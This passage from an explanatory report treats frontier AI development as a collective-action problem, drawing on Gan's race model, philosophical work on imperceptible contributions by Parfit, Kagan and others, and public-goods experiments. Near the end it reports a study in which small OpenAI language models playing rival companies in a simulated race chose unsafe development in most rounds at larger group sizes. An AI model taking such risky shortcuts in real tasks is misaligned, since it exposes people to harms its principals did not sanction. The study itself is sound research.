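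One developer acting alone achieves a slightly larger share of the common rule's gain when the initial risk is 25% than when it is 75%. If it cut its research to the rule's level and its rivals did not respond, the risk would fall from 25% to about 18.5%. That is 31% of the common rule's gain, compared with about 20% in the 75% case. The share is larger because each rival poses less risk, so one of them is less likely to cause a catastrophe anyway. However, the developer removes only 6.5 percentage points of risk, rather than the 14 it removes in the 75% case.

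The model stops working as Gan set it up if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%. Developers would then spend more than half their computing power on capability research even if speed did not affect the prize. The model fails in the same way if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because each month is then so dangerous that getting through the period quickly becomes safer. Other assumptions change the size of the effects, but in every case Gan reports with a risk of 25% or more, removing the prize first closes most of the gap.

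### Spending on safety instead of slowing down

The restrained developer in Gan's example does less capability research but no extra safety research, so his 27% is a result about speed. It does not measure what happens if a developer moves a tenth of its computing power into safety work, as in this report's opening example.

Gan examined what happens when every developer has to spend more on safety. If the safety share rises from 5% to 25%, the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. It would fall further if the developers did not respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. Safer development makes each month of delay less valuable, so they have less reason to hold back. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but does not limit speed, will not slow the race.

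Better safety research has a similar effect. If developers learned 25% more from each month of research and kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Racing developers speed up in response, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tested, the extra speed cancels between 26% and 34% of the risk reduction. This is another form of crowding out, in which developers speed up rather than cut safety spending. Because the crowding out is only partial, a developer that published a better safety method would lower the risk even if all its rivals used the method to go faster.

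### Publishing capability research

Gan found one change besides a common rule that would slow racing developers to the coordinated speed. Every developer would have to immediately publish everything it learned about making AI more capable. They would then all work from the same frontier and arrive at the same time, so speed would not affect the prize.

Full publication would also remove the free-rider problem over speed. When one developer does more research, everyone's AI becomes more advanced and more dangerous. With *N* developers, one developer's extra research speeds up the common arrival by one *N*th as much as if all of them had done it, and adds one *N*th as much hazard. The gain in speed and the added hazard shrink in the same proportion, so the developer accepts a delay whenever *V* ≥ *r*, as it would under a common rule. In the three-developer example, average research falls to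 0.06%.

This is compatible with the earlier finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the models differ in what developers learn and whether they can respond to it over time. In Armstrong and his co-authors' race, developers learn how far ahead their rivals are and can still pull ahead of them. In Gan's ideal case, they receive the research itself, so none can gain a lead. Fudenberg and Koh's developers, like Armstrong's, learn only about one another's progress, but they can respond to it over time, so the information helps them sustain restraint.

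Real publication falls short of the ideal, and part of the race returns if developers publish late or keep some work private. Published research also reaches foreign rivals, which Gan left out. The result also requires every developer to take part. If only one company published its capability research, it would get nothing back and would give any lead it had to its rivals, who could use the research to go faster.

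## Moral arguments about contributions too small to notice

If one developer's restraint lowers the joint risk only slightly, its leaders may decide they have no moral reason to hold back. Philosophers have argued about similar decisions for decades, usually in much larger groups, such as voters, polluters and people who buy meat. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, describes these as cases where people together cause a morally significant outcome, yet each person's act seems to make little or no difference to it.

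The puzzle is hardest for consequentialists, who judge an act by comparing its results with those of the alternatives. They object to pollution because it makes people ill. But if no single factory's smoke affects anyone's health, they seem to have no objection to any one factory, even when thousands of them together make many people ill. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) thought such cases should trouble consequentialists more than the usual counterexamples, because here only consequences are at stake and the theory still seems to give the wrong answer.

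### Parfit's five mistakes

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that people who dismiss their own contributions to a large group's efforts make mistakes in "moral mathematics", of which he listed five.

The first mistake is to credit each contributor with an equal share of the total. Suppose floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Four people are already on their way, and a fifth could either join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people without help. An equal share of the miners' rescue would be twenty lives, which is more than ten, but joining would save no additional miners and the ten would die. Now suppose only three others are coming, and the extra person could save fifty people elsewhere. An equal share would be 25 lives, which is fewer than fifty, but if that person went elsewhere, all hundred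 miners would die. Parfit's rule is to compare all the consequences of acting with all the consequences of not acting, including how other people would respond.

The second mistake is to consider only what each act does by itself. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither gunman changes the outcome. Parfit held that both act wrongly because they kill him together.

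The third mistake is to ignore very small chances. Parfit used an estimate that a voter in a large, closely divided state had a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of deciding a US presidential election. If the better candidate would benefit 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of a vote is twice the average benefit to each American. Voting is then worthwhile if the average American would gain more than half of what the voter gives up by voting, although a voter who counted only their own gain should stay at home. Parfit also considered engineers who ignore a one-in-a-million daily chance that a reactor component will cause a catastrophe. With a hundred reactors and a thousand such components in each, there would be a catastrophe about every ten days.

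The fourth and fifth mistakes are to ignore very small or imperceptible effects, even when they fall on many people. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus might delay a thousand others by two seconds each. Nobody would mind losing two seconds, but the delays add up to 33 minutes.

Parfit imagined a thousand torturers to show what is wrong with ignoring imperceptible effects. Each torturer has one victim and turns the switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. The victim cannot notice any single turn, but together the turns cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit called these the Harmless Torturers and argued that each acts just as wrongly as before.

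He gave two explanations. One is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer slightly harms each of a thousand people, and the total harm is as large as before. The other is that each torturer knowingly belongs to a group that together causes great suffering, even if no member's act harms anyone by itself.

The explanations differ on whether a torturer who acts alone does wrong. Suppose his thousand victims are already in pain from natural causes, and he increases each victim's pain imperceptibly. He has done a thousand tiny harms, but he does not belong to a group that together causes the suffering. Parfit was inclined to condemn him, but many people he knew disagreed, so he preferred to rely on what groups do together, which he considered less controversial.

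Parfit later changed his mind. In a rough draft titled *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) wrote that the mistake had been his own and that moral reasoning never needs to appeal to what groups do together. Without that appeal, each contributor's reason to act has to come from the effects of single acts.

### Kagan's argument from expected effects

Kagan tried to give such an explanation. He started by asking how a large number of acts could together cause harm when no single act seems to cause any. One possibility is that most acts change nothing but one triggers a large change. The other is that every act changes some physical quantity, such as an electric current, by too little for anyone to perceive. Real cases may mix the two.

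In the simplest triggering case, *n* people act, and one unknown act triggers the whole harm, *B*. Each person therefore has a 1/*n* chance of triggering it, so the expected harm of each act is *B*/*n*. If the acts also bring a total benefit of *g*, each brings *g*/*n*. So if the group does more harm than good, each member's act does too, in expectation.

Kagan's main example is a shop that orders chickens in crates of 25. He assumed that a chicken suffers more on a factory farm than its buyer enjoys eating it. The butcher does not react to a single sale, but orders another crate each time customers have bought 25 chickens. A buyer has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more:

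1/25 × 25 = 1

The expected effect of buying one chicken is that one more chicken is raised and killed, which is also the average effect of a purchase. The expected effect is the same with larger crates, because a 1 in 100 chance of causing an order for 100 chickens also averages out to one.

Kagan pointed out that a customer makes a difference only if the day's total is a multiple of 25. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken, any one of them, not just the 25th, could have prevented the order by staying away. If 67 people buy one, nobody could have prevented either of the two orders, because the shop would also have ordered two crates after 66 sales. A buyer with no idea of the total should put the chance that it is a multiple of 25 at 1 in 25, so the expected effect is still one chicken.

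This calculation depends on the buyer not knowing whether the purchase will trigger another order. Suppose a buyer learns from a reliable source that the shop orders at multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. The buyer then knows that one more sale changes nothing. Kagan accepted that consequentialists would not object to the purchase, unless it encouraged other people to eat chicken.

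If an act's effects are imperceptible, it may have no chance of causing a harm that matters, so its expected harm may be zero. Kagan argued that if a series of acts together causes pain, the effects of those acts cannot all be imperceptible. Suppose a thousand people each control one switch on a torture machine. With every switch off, the victim says he is not in pain, and with every switch on, he says he is in agony. If each setting felt exactly like the one before, he would give the same answer at setting 1 as at setting 0, the same at 2 as at 1, and so on, and would still deny being in pain at setting 1,000. But at that setting he says he is in agony, so at least one switch must change how he feels. Nobody knows which switch it is, so everyone who turns one on risks causing a noticeable increase in his pain.

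The increase may be easy to miss. The victim might report mild discomfort ten times in a hundred at one setting and eleven times at the next. He might also feel no difference when he compares settings 66 and 67 directly, yet be able to distinguish 67, but not 66, from setting 0. If Kagan is right, all these cases involve triggers, and an appeal to expected effects covers them.

### What a contributor already knows

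Budolfson (2018) argued in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that expected effects give the wrong answer even if every case has a trigger. One person's expected effect equals the average effect only if they have no information about how far away the trigger is, and people often have some.

His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 cheap paper T-shirts each month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour buys the rest and burns them in a stove. If Richard sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next month. A sale can trigger 5,000 extra shirts, but only if exactly 18,000 other people buy one.

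For a purchase to have an expected effect of one shirt, the chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy would have to be 1 in 5,000. Suppose Richard's monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, which allows for more variation than he has ever seen. That chance is then about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect of a purchase is less than a ten-millionth of a shirt.

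Budolfson argued that the meat industry also has buffers, which absorb small changes in demand before they reach the farm. Shops and wholesalers sell old meat for dog food or animal feed. When conditions worsen, ranchers may feed their cattle less instead of breeding fewer. The buffers can be small as long as they are reliable. He wrote that, in general, the chance of triggering a change depends somewhat on how many people are involved, but much more on how far the total is likely to be from a trigger.

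In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden replied that buffers move the triggers farther apart without removing them. A person is then less likely to reach a trigger, but reaching one has a larger effect. The expected effect of buying one of Richard's shirts is tiny because the buyer knows exactly where the trigger is. If the buyer knew only that the trigger was equally likely to be at any number from 12,501 to 17,500, the purchase would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of adding 5,000 shirts. The expected effect would again be one shirt. Most people who buy meat know that there are buffers but not where the triggers are.

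Hedden also thought that Budolfson gave too little weight to long-term effects. Lower profits this year might leave a rancher with less money to raise cattle next year, or persuade another to switch to sheep. The expected effect also does not have to equal the average effect for a purchase to be wrong. If one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, buying a chicken is wrong even if the expected effect is only a hundredth of a chicken.

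Hedden conceded that no general argument can replace evidence about a particular case. Someone with good evidence of being far from any trigger has an expected effect close to zero, and people often don't think such a person acts wrongly. For example, everyone would starve if nobody farmed, but people don't blame office workers for not growing food.

Richard Yetter Chappell also replied to this problem in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), arguing that the best reasons for one consequentialist not to bother apply equally well to a group of them. If a hundred people give up meat and buffers absorb the whole change, the group has achieved nothing, so it is no paradox that none of its members did.

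### Harms without a clear trigger

In *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), Julia Nefsky questioned whether every case has a trigger. Much of the dispute concerns vagueness. No single grain of sand turns a few grains into a heap, and perhaps no single switch turns discomfort into pain. The torture victim has to change his answer somewhere between the first setting and the last, but a critic of Kagan can say that the change shows only where the victim happened to draw a line, not that one more switch made him feel worse.

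Chappell argues in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) that such examples misdescribe the harm. Either many of the acts each make a very small difference, or a few of them make a large one, and the expected effect is much the same either way. How badly someone feels can vary by degrees, even though the word "pain" may be vague.

Hedden agreed with the critics that earlier attempts to prove that every case has a trigger were flawed, and he offered a new proof. If each outcome in a series is exactly as good as the one before, the last is exactly as good as the first. So if the last is worse than the first, at least one outcome is not exactly as good as the one before it.

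This does not prove that any single step makes things worse, because two outcomes can be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. Two very different careers may be on a par, since slightly higher pay in one would not make it the better choice. A long series of steps could therefore end badly without any step making the outcome worse than it was just before. Hedden accepted that such cases have no trigger, but he argued that an attractive theory of how to choose between options on a par still generally implies that one should not take part.

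Another difficulty arises when the total harm is small compared with what the contributors gain. If a thousand torturers share one victim, each causes about a thousandth of the pain, and even a slight benefit to each torturer might outweigh that. If every torturer's benefit does outweigh a thousandth of the pain, their combined benefit outweighs all of it, so a consequentialist who accepts the individual acts must also accept the torture as a whole. Many people would reject both conclusions, but they would be objecting to adding up benefits and harms in this way, and the same objection would apply to one torturer who caused all the pain.

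### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gave the example of a woman who votes for Hillary Clinton, not expecting to decide the election but thinking of her vote as real progress towards a Clinton victory. If pressed, she may fall back on saying that voting expresses support or is a citizen's duty. Nefsky thought that the voter's original idea was right, and that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to whether it happens.

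On Nefsky's account, roughly, an act can help bring about an outcome if, at the time, the outcome might still not happen because too few people act that way. Adding a pint of water to a cart helps thirsty people if the cart might still end up with too little to relieve their thirst. Once the cart is full, another pint overflows. A developer's payment towards the shared testing laboratory described earlier would help if the laboratory might still fail because it had too few contributors, even if enough others turned out to pay.

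In that example, the payment might also change the outcome, so its expected effects already give the developer a reason to pay. Nefsky's account adds something only when the contributor has no chance of changing the outcome, and her critics doubt that it provides a reason in those cases. Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, argued that the account gives troubling results in some cases, which suggests that it may not supply a reason to help in any. Asker argued that the account fails to meet Nefsky's own three conditions for solving the problem.

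Nefsky also objected, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, that relying on expected effects leads to a dilemma about what individuals owe. If the expected harm of a car journey is negligible, the approach implies no duty to drive less. If the harm outweighs the journey's benefits, the approach implies that nearly every such journey is wrong, which seems too strict. She favoured an "imperfect" duty, which requires people to do their part but leaves them some choice about when and how.

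### "If I don't, someone else will"

A contributor may seem to make a large difference but make none once others have responded. Parfit gave the example of someone who can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. If a bystander will certainly save the life anyway, the rescuer should save the arm, because saving the life would add nothing.

The same reasoning can seem to excuse harm. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a tool that would cause 100 units of harm a year. If a rival would release an identical tool on the same day, declining to release it prevents no harm. But replacement is often later, less certain or less complete:

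| What the rival would do | Expected harm prevented in the first year |
|---|---|
| Release an identical tool the same day | 0 |
| Release an identical tool six months later | 50 |
| Release an identical tool the same day, with a probability of 80% | 20 |
| Release a tool half as harmful the same day | 50 |
| Release a tool half as harmful the same day, with a probability of 80% | 60 |

In general, if the first tool would cause harm *h*, a rival would replace it immediately with probability *r*, and the replacement would be *s* times as harmful, then declining prevents

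*h*(1 − *rs*)

Declining increases harm if a replacement is certain and would be more harmful. When *r* is 1 and *s* is 1.5, declining adds 50 units of harm. A developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use this to argue for taking part, although it has an obvious interest in believing that *s* is high.

When one supplier withdraws from a market, rivals usually replace only part of what it sold. The price rises, so rivals sell more and some customers buy less. If rivals and customers respond equally strongly to the price, rivals replace half of the lost supply. In a race to reach some level of capability, withdrawing mostly causes delay. As calculated earlier, if rivals keep to their schedules, a leader's pause delays the frontier by at most the length of its lead.

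Some philosophers hold that people who take part in a harm are not excused even if someone else would certainly have taken their place. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit condemned two gunmen who shot the same victim, although each could truthfully say that the other would have killed the victim anyway. To decide who belongs to a group that causes a harm, he looked for the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. By that test, if two developers each release a harmful tool because the other will, they cause the harm together, since it would not have happened if both had held back.

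The test excuses some people. Suppose one man gives a victim a poison that is certain to cause a painful death, and a second man then saves another person's life by an act that kills the victim painlessly before the poison does. The poisoner could have prevented the death by himself, so the smallest group consists only of him. Parfit concluded that the second man does nothing wrong.

Petersson notes in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that Parfit's case for looking at sets of acts rests mainly on intuitions about harms that any one of several acts would have been enough to cause. A consequentialist who rejects those intuitions can still usually condemn two gunmen who each fire a fatal shot at the same person. If each is only 90% sure that the other will fire, each accepts a 10% chance of causing a death that would not otherwise have happened.

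People who believe in rights have another answer. Budolfson wrote that someone who joins a group assault violates the victim's rights even if the assault would have been just as bad without them. He was more doubtful about the philosopher Tom Regan's argument that it is wrong to buy from an industry that violates animals' rights. He replied that if one purchase cannot be expected to affect the industry's revenue, it is hard to say that the buyer is supporting the wrong. A developer that releases a dangerous model is more like the person who joins the assault than the buyer, because its own product exposes people to danger.

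"Someone else will" is a much better reason for not doing a good deed than for doing a harmful one. Parfit held that nobody has a moral reason to join a group that is already large enough to provide the whole benefit. If rivals are certain to fund a piece of safety research in full, a developer should spend its money on something else.

### The problem of many hands

Even when every contributor makes a large difference, it may be unclear who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Many officials contribute to a government's decisions in different ways, so it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for what the government does. Thompson argued for judging officials personally by what they caused and whether they acted knowingly and freely. He rejected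 blaming whoever is in charge, because leaders may not know about or control what their subordinates do. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that ignores how much more some people did than others.

Ibo van de Poel and colleagues defined the problem more narrowly in *The Problem of Many Hands* (2012), as one that arises when a group is morally responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. They held that blaming someone is reasonable only if that person was capable of acting responsibly, helped cause the outcome, knew or could have known about it, acted freely and did something wrong. Each member may fail to meet at least one of these conditions, even though the group could have prevented the outcome.

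For example, suppose one developer publishes a new training method, a second uses it to build a powerful model, and a third copies that model without its safeguards. A disaster follows that would not have happened without all three, yet each developer has some excuse. The first could not have foreseen how others would use its method. The second followed every accepted standard. The third did not know why the safeguards mattered, because the second had kept its test results private.

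This problem of blame does not weaken the reason to act beforehand. If any of the three had known that its step would complete the chain, it would have had a very strong reason to stop. Developers can remove some of the excuses in advance by sharing test results or agreeing on who must check a model before others build on it.

### Arguments that depend on large numbers

Parfit thought that common-sense morality works best in small communities, where anyone who does a lot of harm must noticeably affect particular people. The Harmless Torturers are hard to judge because there are a thousand of them. If there were only five, each would cause about a fifth of the victims' pain. Kagan's argument about the thousand switches and the dispute over vagueness therefore matter little for frontier AI, where a handful of companies may account for most of the danger.

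In an earlier example, one of five developers halved its own risk and lowered the joint risk of disaster by 3.3 percentage points, which is a 1 in 30 chance of preventing a disaster. Nobody could feel that change, but everyone would notice the disaster it makes less likely. Parfit thought it plausible, though wrong, to claim that an imperceptible benefit is no benefit, but he did not think it plausible to claim that a small chance is no chance.

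Budolfson's objection is weaker in a small group if the contributor has only statistical knowledge of what others will do. Richard's sales are predictable because thousands of customers decide separately, and four rival companies are too few to produce that regularity. But a developer may know a great deal about particular rivals. If the testing laboratory needs three payers and three of the four rivals have firmly refused, the developer knows that the laboratory cannot open even if it pays.

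Replacement and the problem of many hands do not depend on large numbers. One willing rival is enough to replace a developer that holds back, and Parfit's example involves only two gunmen. Large numbers are more relevant to the choices of an AI company's customers. Someone who cancels one of several million subscriptions is in much the same position as Kagan's chicken buyer, and whether canceling has any expected effect on the company's plans depends on the same facts about triggers and buffers.

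## Experiments on group size, thresholds and restraint

Experimenters can have groups of volunteers play games for money and vary the number of players while keeping most of the rules the same, which nobody can do with the AI industry itself. Few of these experiments concern AI, but they test the same theories of free riding, thresholds and weakest links.

### Group size and the return on a contribution

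In the standard public goods game, each player gets some tokens every round and divides them between a private account and a group account. Players keep the tokens they put in the private account. Each token in the group account pays every player, including the contributor, a fraction *r* of its value. When *r* is below 1, a player always earns more by keeping a token. When *r* times the number of players, *N*, is above 1, the group earns most if everyone contributes everything. In the opening example, *r* is 0.25 and the five developers together gain 1.25 times the cost.

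Self-interested players who understand the game should contribute nothing, whatever the values of *r* and *N*. Real players usually contribute some of their tokens, so experimenters can measure how much each value affects contributions. They have to vary the two separately because a group can grow in two ways. If *r* stays the same, each contribution does more good in total, because newcomers benefit without taking anything from the others. If the total benefit of a contribution stays the same, *r* falls because more people share it.

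*Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) compared groups of four and ten at returns of 0.30 and 0.75. Players contributed more when the return was higher. Group size alone made no statistically significant difference, and larger groups did worse only when the return fell as they grew.

To test groups larger than ten, Isaac, Walker and Williams ran 87 more experiments with 1,908 participants, in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 (*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, 1994). Each participant had 50 tokens in each of ten rounds. Large groups are expensive to pay in cash, so most participants were students who earned up to three extra points on their course grade. Their rounds lasted several days, and a student who missed one contributed nothing by default.

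Groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10 when the return was 0.30, but group size made no discernible difference when the return was 0.75. The large groups' totals understate how much the participating students gave, because under the default rule anyone who missed the deadline contributed nothing. In the later rounds, 35% to 45% of the students in groups of 100 missed the deadline, yet these groups contributed 30% to 40% of their tokens. If 40% of a group missed a round and the group contributed 35%, the students who took part gave an average of 58% of their tokens.

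Isaac and his co-authors suggested that larger groups might give more because everyone has more to gain if the whole group cooperates, and because a contributor needs less help from each of the others to come out ahead. To break even, a player who contributes one token needs the other players to contribute an average of (1 − *r*)/(*r*(*N* − 1)) tokens each.

| Players | Return per person | Gain to each player per round if everyone contributes everything | Tokens needed from each other player to break even |
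|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | $0.10 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.30 | $1.00 | 0.26 |
| 40 | 0.30 | $5.50 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.30 | $14.50 | 0.02 |
| 40 | 0.03 | $0.10 | 0.83 |

The last row resembles the first on both measures. When Isaac and colleagues ran seven groups of 40 with a return of 0.03, contributions fell to the low levels they had seen in groups of four with a return of 0.30. In the opening example, the first developer would break even only if each of its four rivals contributed three-quarters as much as it did, which is why it needed a 75% chance that they would follow.

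Neither measure explains all the results, because both imply that groups of 100 should contribute more at a return of 0.75 than at 0.30, but these groups did not.

### Very small returns in large groups

Olson's argument concerned large groups in which one member's contribution has almost no effect on anyone. At a return of 0.30, a contribution has far more effect than that. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, linked laboratories at four German universities so that up to 100 students could play together for cash. Each student had €1.20 in each of ten rounds. The researchers ran eight groups of each kind.

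| Players | Return per person | Total return on €1 | Share contributed in first round | Share contributed in last round | Average over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | €2.00 | 42% | 13% | 27% |
| 60 | 0.02 | €1.20 | 26% | 3% | 11% |
| 60 | 0.04 | €2.40 | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.02 | €2.00 | 32% | 4% | 13% |
| 100 | 0.04 | €4.00 | 39% | 8% | 23% |

At the same return, groups of 100 contributed slightly more than groups of 60. Doubling the return from 0.02 to 0.04 had a much larger effect, raising average contributions by 70% in groups of 100 and 82% in groups of 60. Groups of 100 with a return of 0.04 did about as well as groups of eight with a return of 0.25; the difference was not statistically significant.

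Weimann and colleagues concluded, contrary to Olson, that large groups can provide a public good even when each person's return is close to zero. The last round supports a less optimistic reading, because by then the large groups were contributing less than a tenth of their money. Those with a return of 0.04 would have earned more than twice as much if everyone had contributed everything. But contributions in the groups of eight had also fallen to 13%, so the decline was not limited to large groups.

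Their explanation is that people contribute more when the advantage of cooperating is more obvious. They measured this advantage as *r* − 1/*N*, the gap between the actual return and the lowest return at which a contribution benefits the group. The gap is 0.003 for 60 players with a return of 0.02, and it rises through 0.010, 0.023 and 0.030 to 0.125 for the groups of eight. Average contributions rise in the same order, from 11% to 27%. They formed this hypothesis after seeing these results, but then tested it on eight more combinations of group size and return and reported that it held.

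In the table, each euro contributed returned €2 to the group both with eight players at 0.25 and with 100 players at 0.02, but the larger groups contributed half as much. Isaac and his co-authors found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Each token contributed returned three to the group both with four players at 0.75 and with ten at 0.30, and the groups of four consistently gave more. They found no such difference between 40 players at 0.75 and 100 players at 0.30, perhaps because both returns were already high for groups of that size.

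Whether a larger group of AI developers contributes less therefore depends on how adding developers changes the return, *r*. A published safety method can help each developer just as much when there are twenty of them as when there are five, so *r* need not fall. But safeguards on a developer's own models can reduce the joint risk less in a larger group. In the earlier example, halving one developer's own risk lowered the joint risk by 3.3 percentage points in a group of five, but by only 0.8 points when twenty developers shared the same total risk. Unless the safeguards also cost each of the twenty much less, the return on them would fall, and larger groups contributed less in the laboratory when the return fell.

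### Groups that have to reach a target

Public goods games of this kind reward every extra token equally. Milinski and colleagues (2008) tested a threshold instead, in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Each student in a group of six started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group's total reached €120, the students kept the money they had left. If not, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it, depending on the group.

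A student who paid an equal share of the target gave €20 and had €20 left. A student who paid nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep €4 when the risk of loss was 90%, €20 when it was 50% and €36 when it was 10%. Reaching the target was therefore clearly worthwhile only at the highest risk. Five of ten groups reached it at 90%, one of ten at 50% and none at 10%.

The failures at 90% are the most relevant to AI. Each group member would have gained by paying an equal share of the target if the others had too, and nobody could profit by letting the group fail. The groups still failed half the time, because some members paid less than their share and the others did not make up the difference. A group of developers that all feared a disaster could fail in the same way.

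In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the effect of uncertainty about the threshold. Groups of ten could discuss targets and make non-binding pledges before contributing. When members knew the threshold was 150 tokens, most groups reached it. When it could be anywhere between 100 and 200 tokens, members contributed so little that a catastrophe was almost certain. Uncertainty about how much the catastrophe would cost did not have this effect. The results match the predictions of Barrett's model.

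### Weakest links and volunteers

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) tested the weakest-link rule. Each player chose a whole number from 1 to 7, which can stand for a level of security. A player earned

$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − $0.10 × (own number)

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. As in the earlier weakest-link example, any number is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it.

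Groups of 14 to 16 students did badly. Many players began with high numbers, but within ten rounds the lowest number in every group had fallen to 1, and most players were choosing it. Most pairs that stayed together reached 7. Results were less consistent when players changed partners every round, so the pairs' success depended on repeated contact as well as small size.

A large group can fail even if nearly everyone is willing to choose 7. If each player has an independent 90% chance of doing so, a pair has an 81% chance of succeeding in a given round, but a group of fifteen has only a 21% chance. After a failure, the players who chose 7 have lost money and have reason to choose a lower number next time.

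*An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) compared groups of two to twelve people in a game where one contributor is enough. As theory predicts, each person was less likely to volunteer in a larger group. But the chance that nobody volunteered also fell as groups grew, whereas in the standard equilibrium it rises.

The researchers attributed the reversal to noise in people's decisions. Players tended to choose the option that paid better, but not always, and in a large group a few extra volunteers are enough to protect everyone. In the earlier example of twenty developers that all know of a fault, each has an 8% chance of disclosing it in equilibrium, and there is an 18% chance that nobody does. If each had a 15% chance of disclosing it, the chance that nobody does would be about 4%.

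### Leading by example

A contributor who acts first and visibly may influence the others. The large-group experiments provide little evidence about this, because players saw only the total or average contribution. If one person in a group of 100 had given everything instead of nothing, the average would have risen by one percentage point, and nobody could have known who was responsible. Isaac and his co-authors noticed that some players' contributions rose and fell sharply from round to round, and suggested that these players might have been trying to signal to the rest.

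In *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment*, Moxnes and van der Heijden (2003) let players invest in something that made them money but harmed everyone in the group. This choice is closer to reckless AI development than donating to a common fund is. In some rounds, one player chose first and the others saw the choice. When the leader set a good example, followers invested 13% less in the harmful option than they did without a leader.

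An effect of that size would rarely make up for the leader's loss. Suppose five developers each plan 10 units of risky work, and one publicly gives up all of its own. If the other four each cut theirs by 13%, they remove 5.2 units in addition to the leader's 10. To make up for its loss in the opening example, the leader would have needed each rival to cut three-quarters of a unit for every unit it cut itself, or 30 units in total. With the 13% cuts, the group still gains about 1.5 times as much as it would from the leader's cut alone.

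If each of nineteen rivals responded as strongly, together they would remove 24.7 units, more than twice the leader's own reduction, so a small influence on each follower can add up in a large group. But the 13% figure comes from small groups, and a developer may pay less attention to one rival among nineteen than to one among four.

### An AI race played by people

In 2026, researchers tested whether people race when unsafe development is rewarded, and whether they respond to a careful rival. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports 173 races between pairs of people recruited online, 340 of whom completed the experiment. Each person played a company, and in every round the two rivals chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development moved it one and a half. Unsafe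 development also paid 1.4 units more per round, whatever the rival did.

The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the expected length was nine rounds. The company that moved furthest won 100 units, and the two companies split the prize if they tied. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A loser never faced a setback and kept its small payments from each round.

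The expected payoffs in a nine-round race show why restraint is difficult to keep up.

| Maximum risk | Each company, if both are always safe | Each company, if both are always unsafe | A company that is unsafe once against a rival that is always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At the two higher risks, both companies do far better if both are always safe. But a company can beat an always-safe rival by half a step with a single unsafe round, and it then faces only a ninth of the maximum risk. The rival gets 8.6 units. Participants often chose the unsafe option, even when the maximum risk was 90%.

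Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They later added a 10% version, in which people chose the unsafe option somewhat more often than at either higher risk. The researchers also expected people's general attitude to risk, which they measured with a separate gamble before the race, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not.

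The rival's last move was a better predictor of a participant's choice. In one of the paper's regressions, the odds that a participant chose the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. A participant with a 50% chance of choosing it after a safe move by the rival would have about a 70% chance after an unsafe one. This suggests that both caution and carelessness can spread from one developer to its rivals.

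This effect may be weaker than it appears. The researchers looked for it only after their main predictions had failed, and they warn that the associations they found don't prove that one move caused the next. In the regression they had planned beforehand, which allows for some pairs being more careless than others throughout, the link to the rival's last move was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance. Part of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairs in which both people were inclined to take risks.

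The title's claim about falling behind also needs qualification. After a round in which both companies had been safe, participants who were ahead were less likely to be unsafe, but this result was barely significant. The same estimates imply that participants who had just been unsafe were slightly more likely to be unsafe again when they were ahead.

### The same race with more players

A second paper, *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), used the same game to study language models. It extended the game to three, four and five players, with the same three levels of risk, but only language models played these larger races. All the companies in a race ran on the same model, either GPT-5-nano or GPT-5.4-nano, both small OpenAI models. The researchers ran ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, or 180 in all.

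| Players | Unsafe choices, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices, GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
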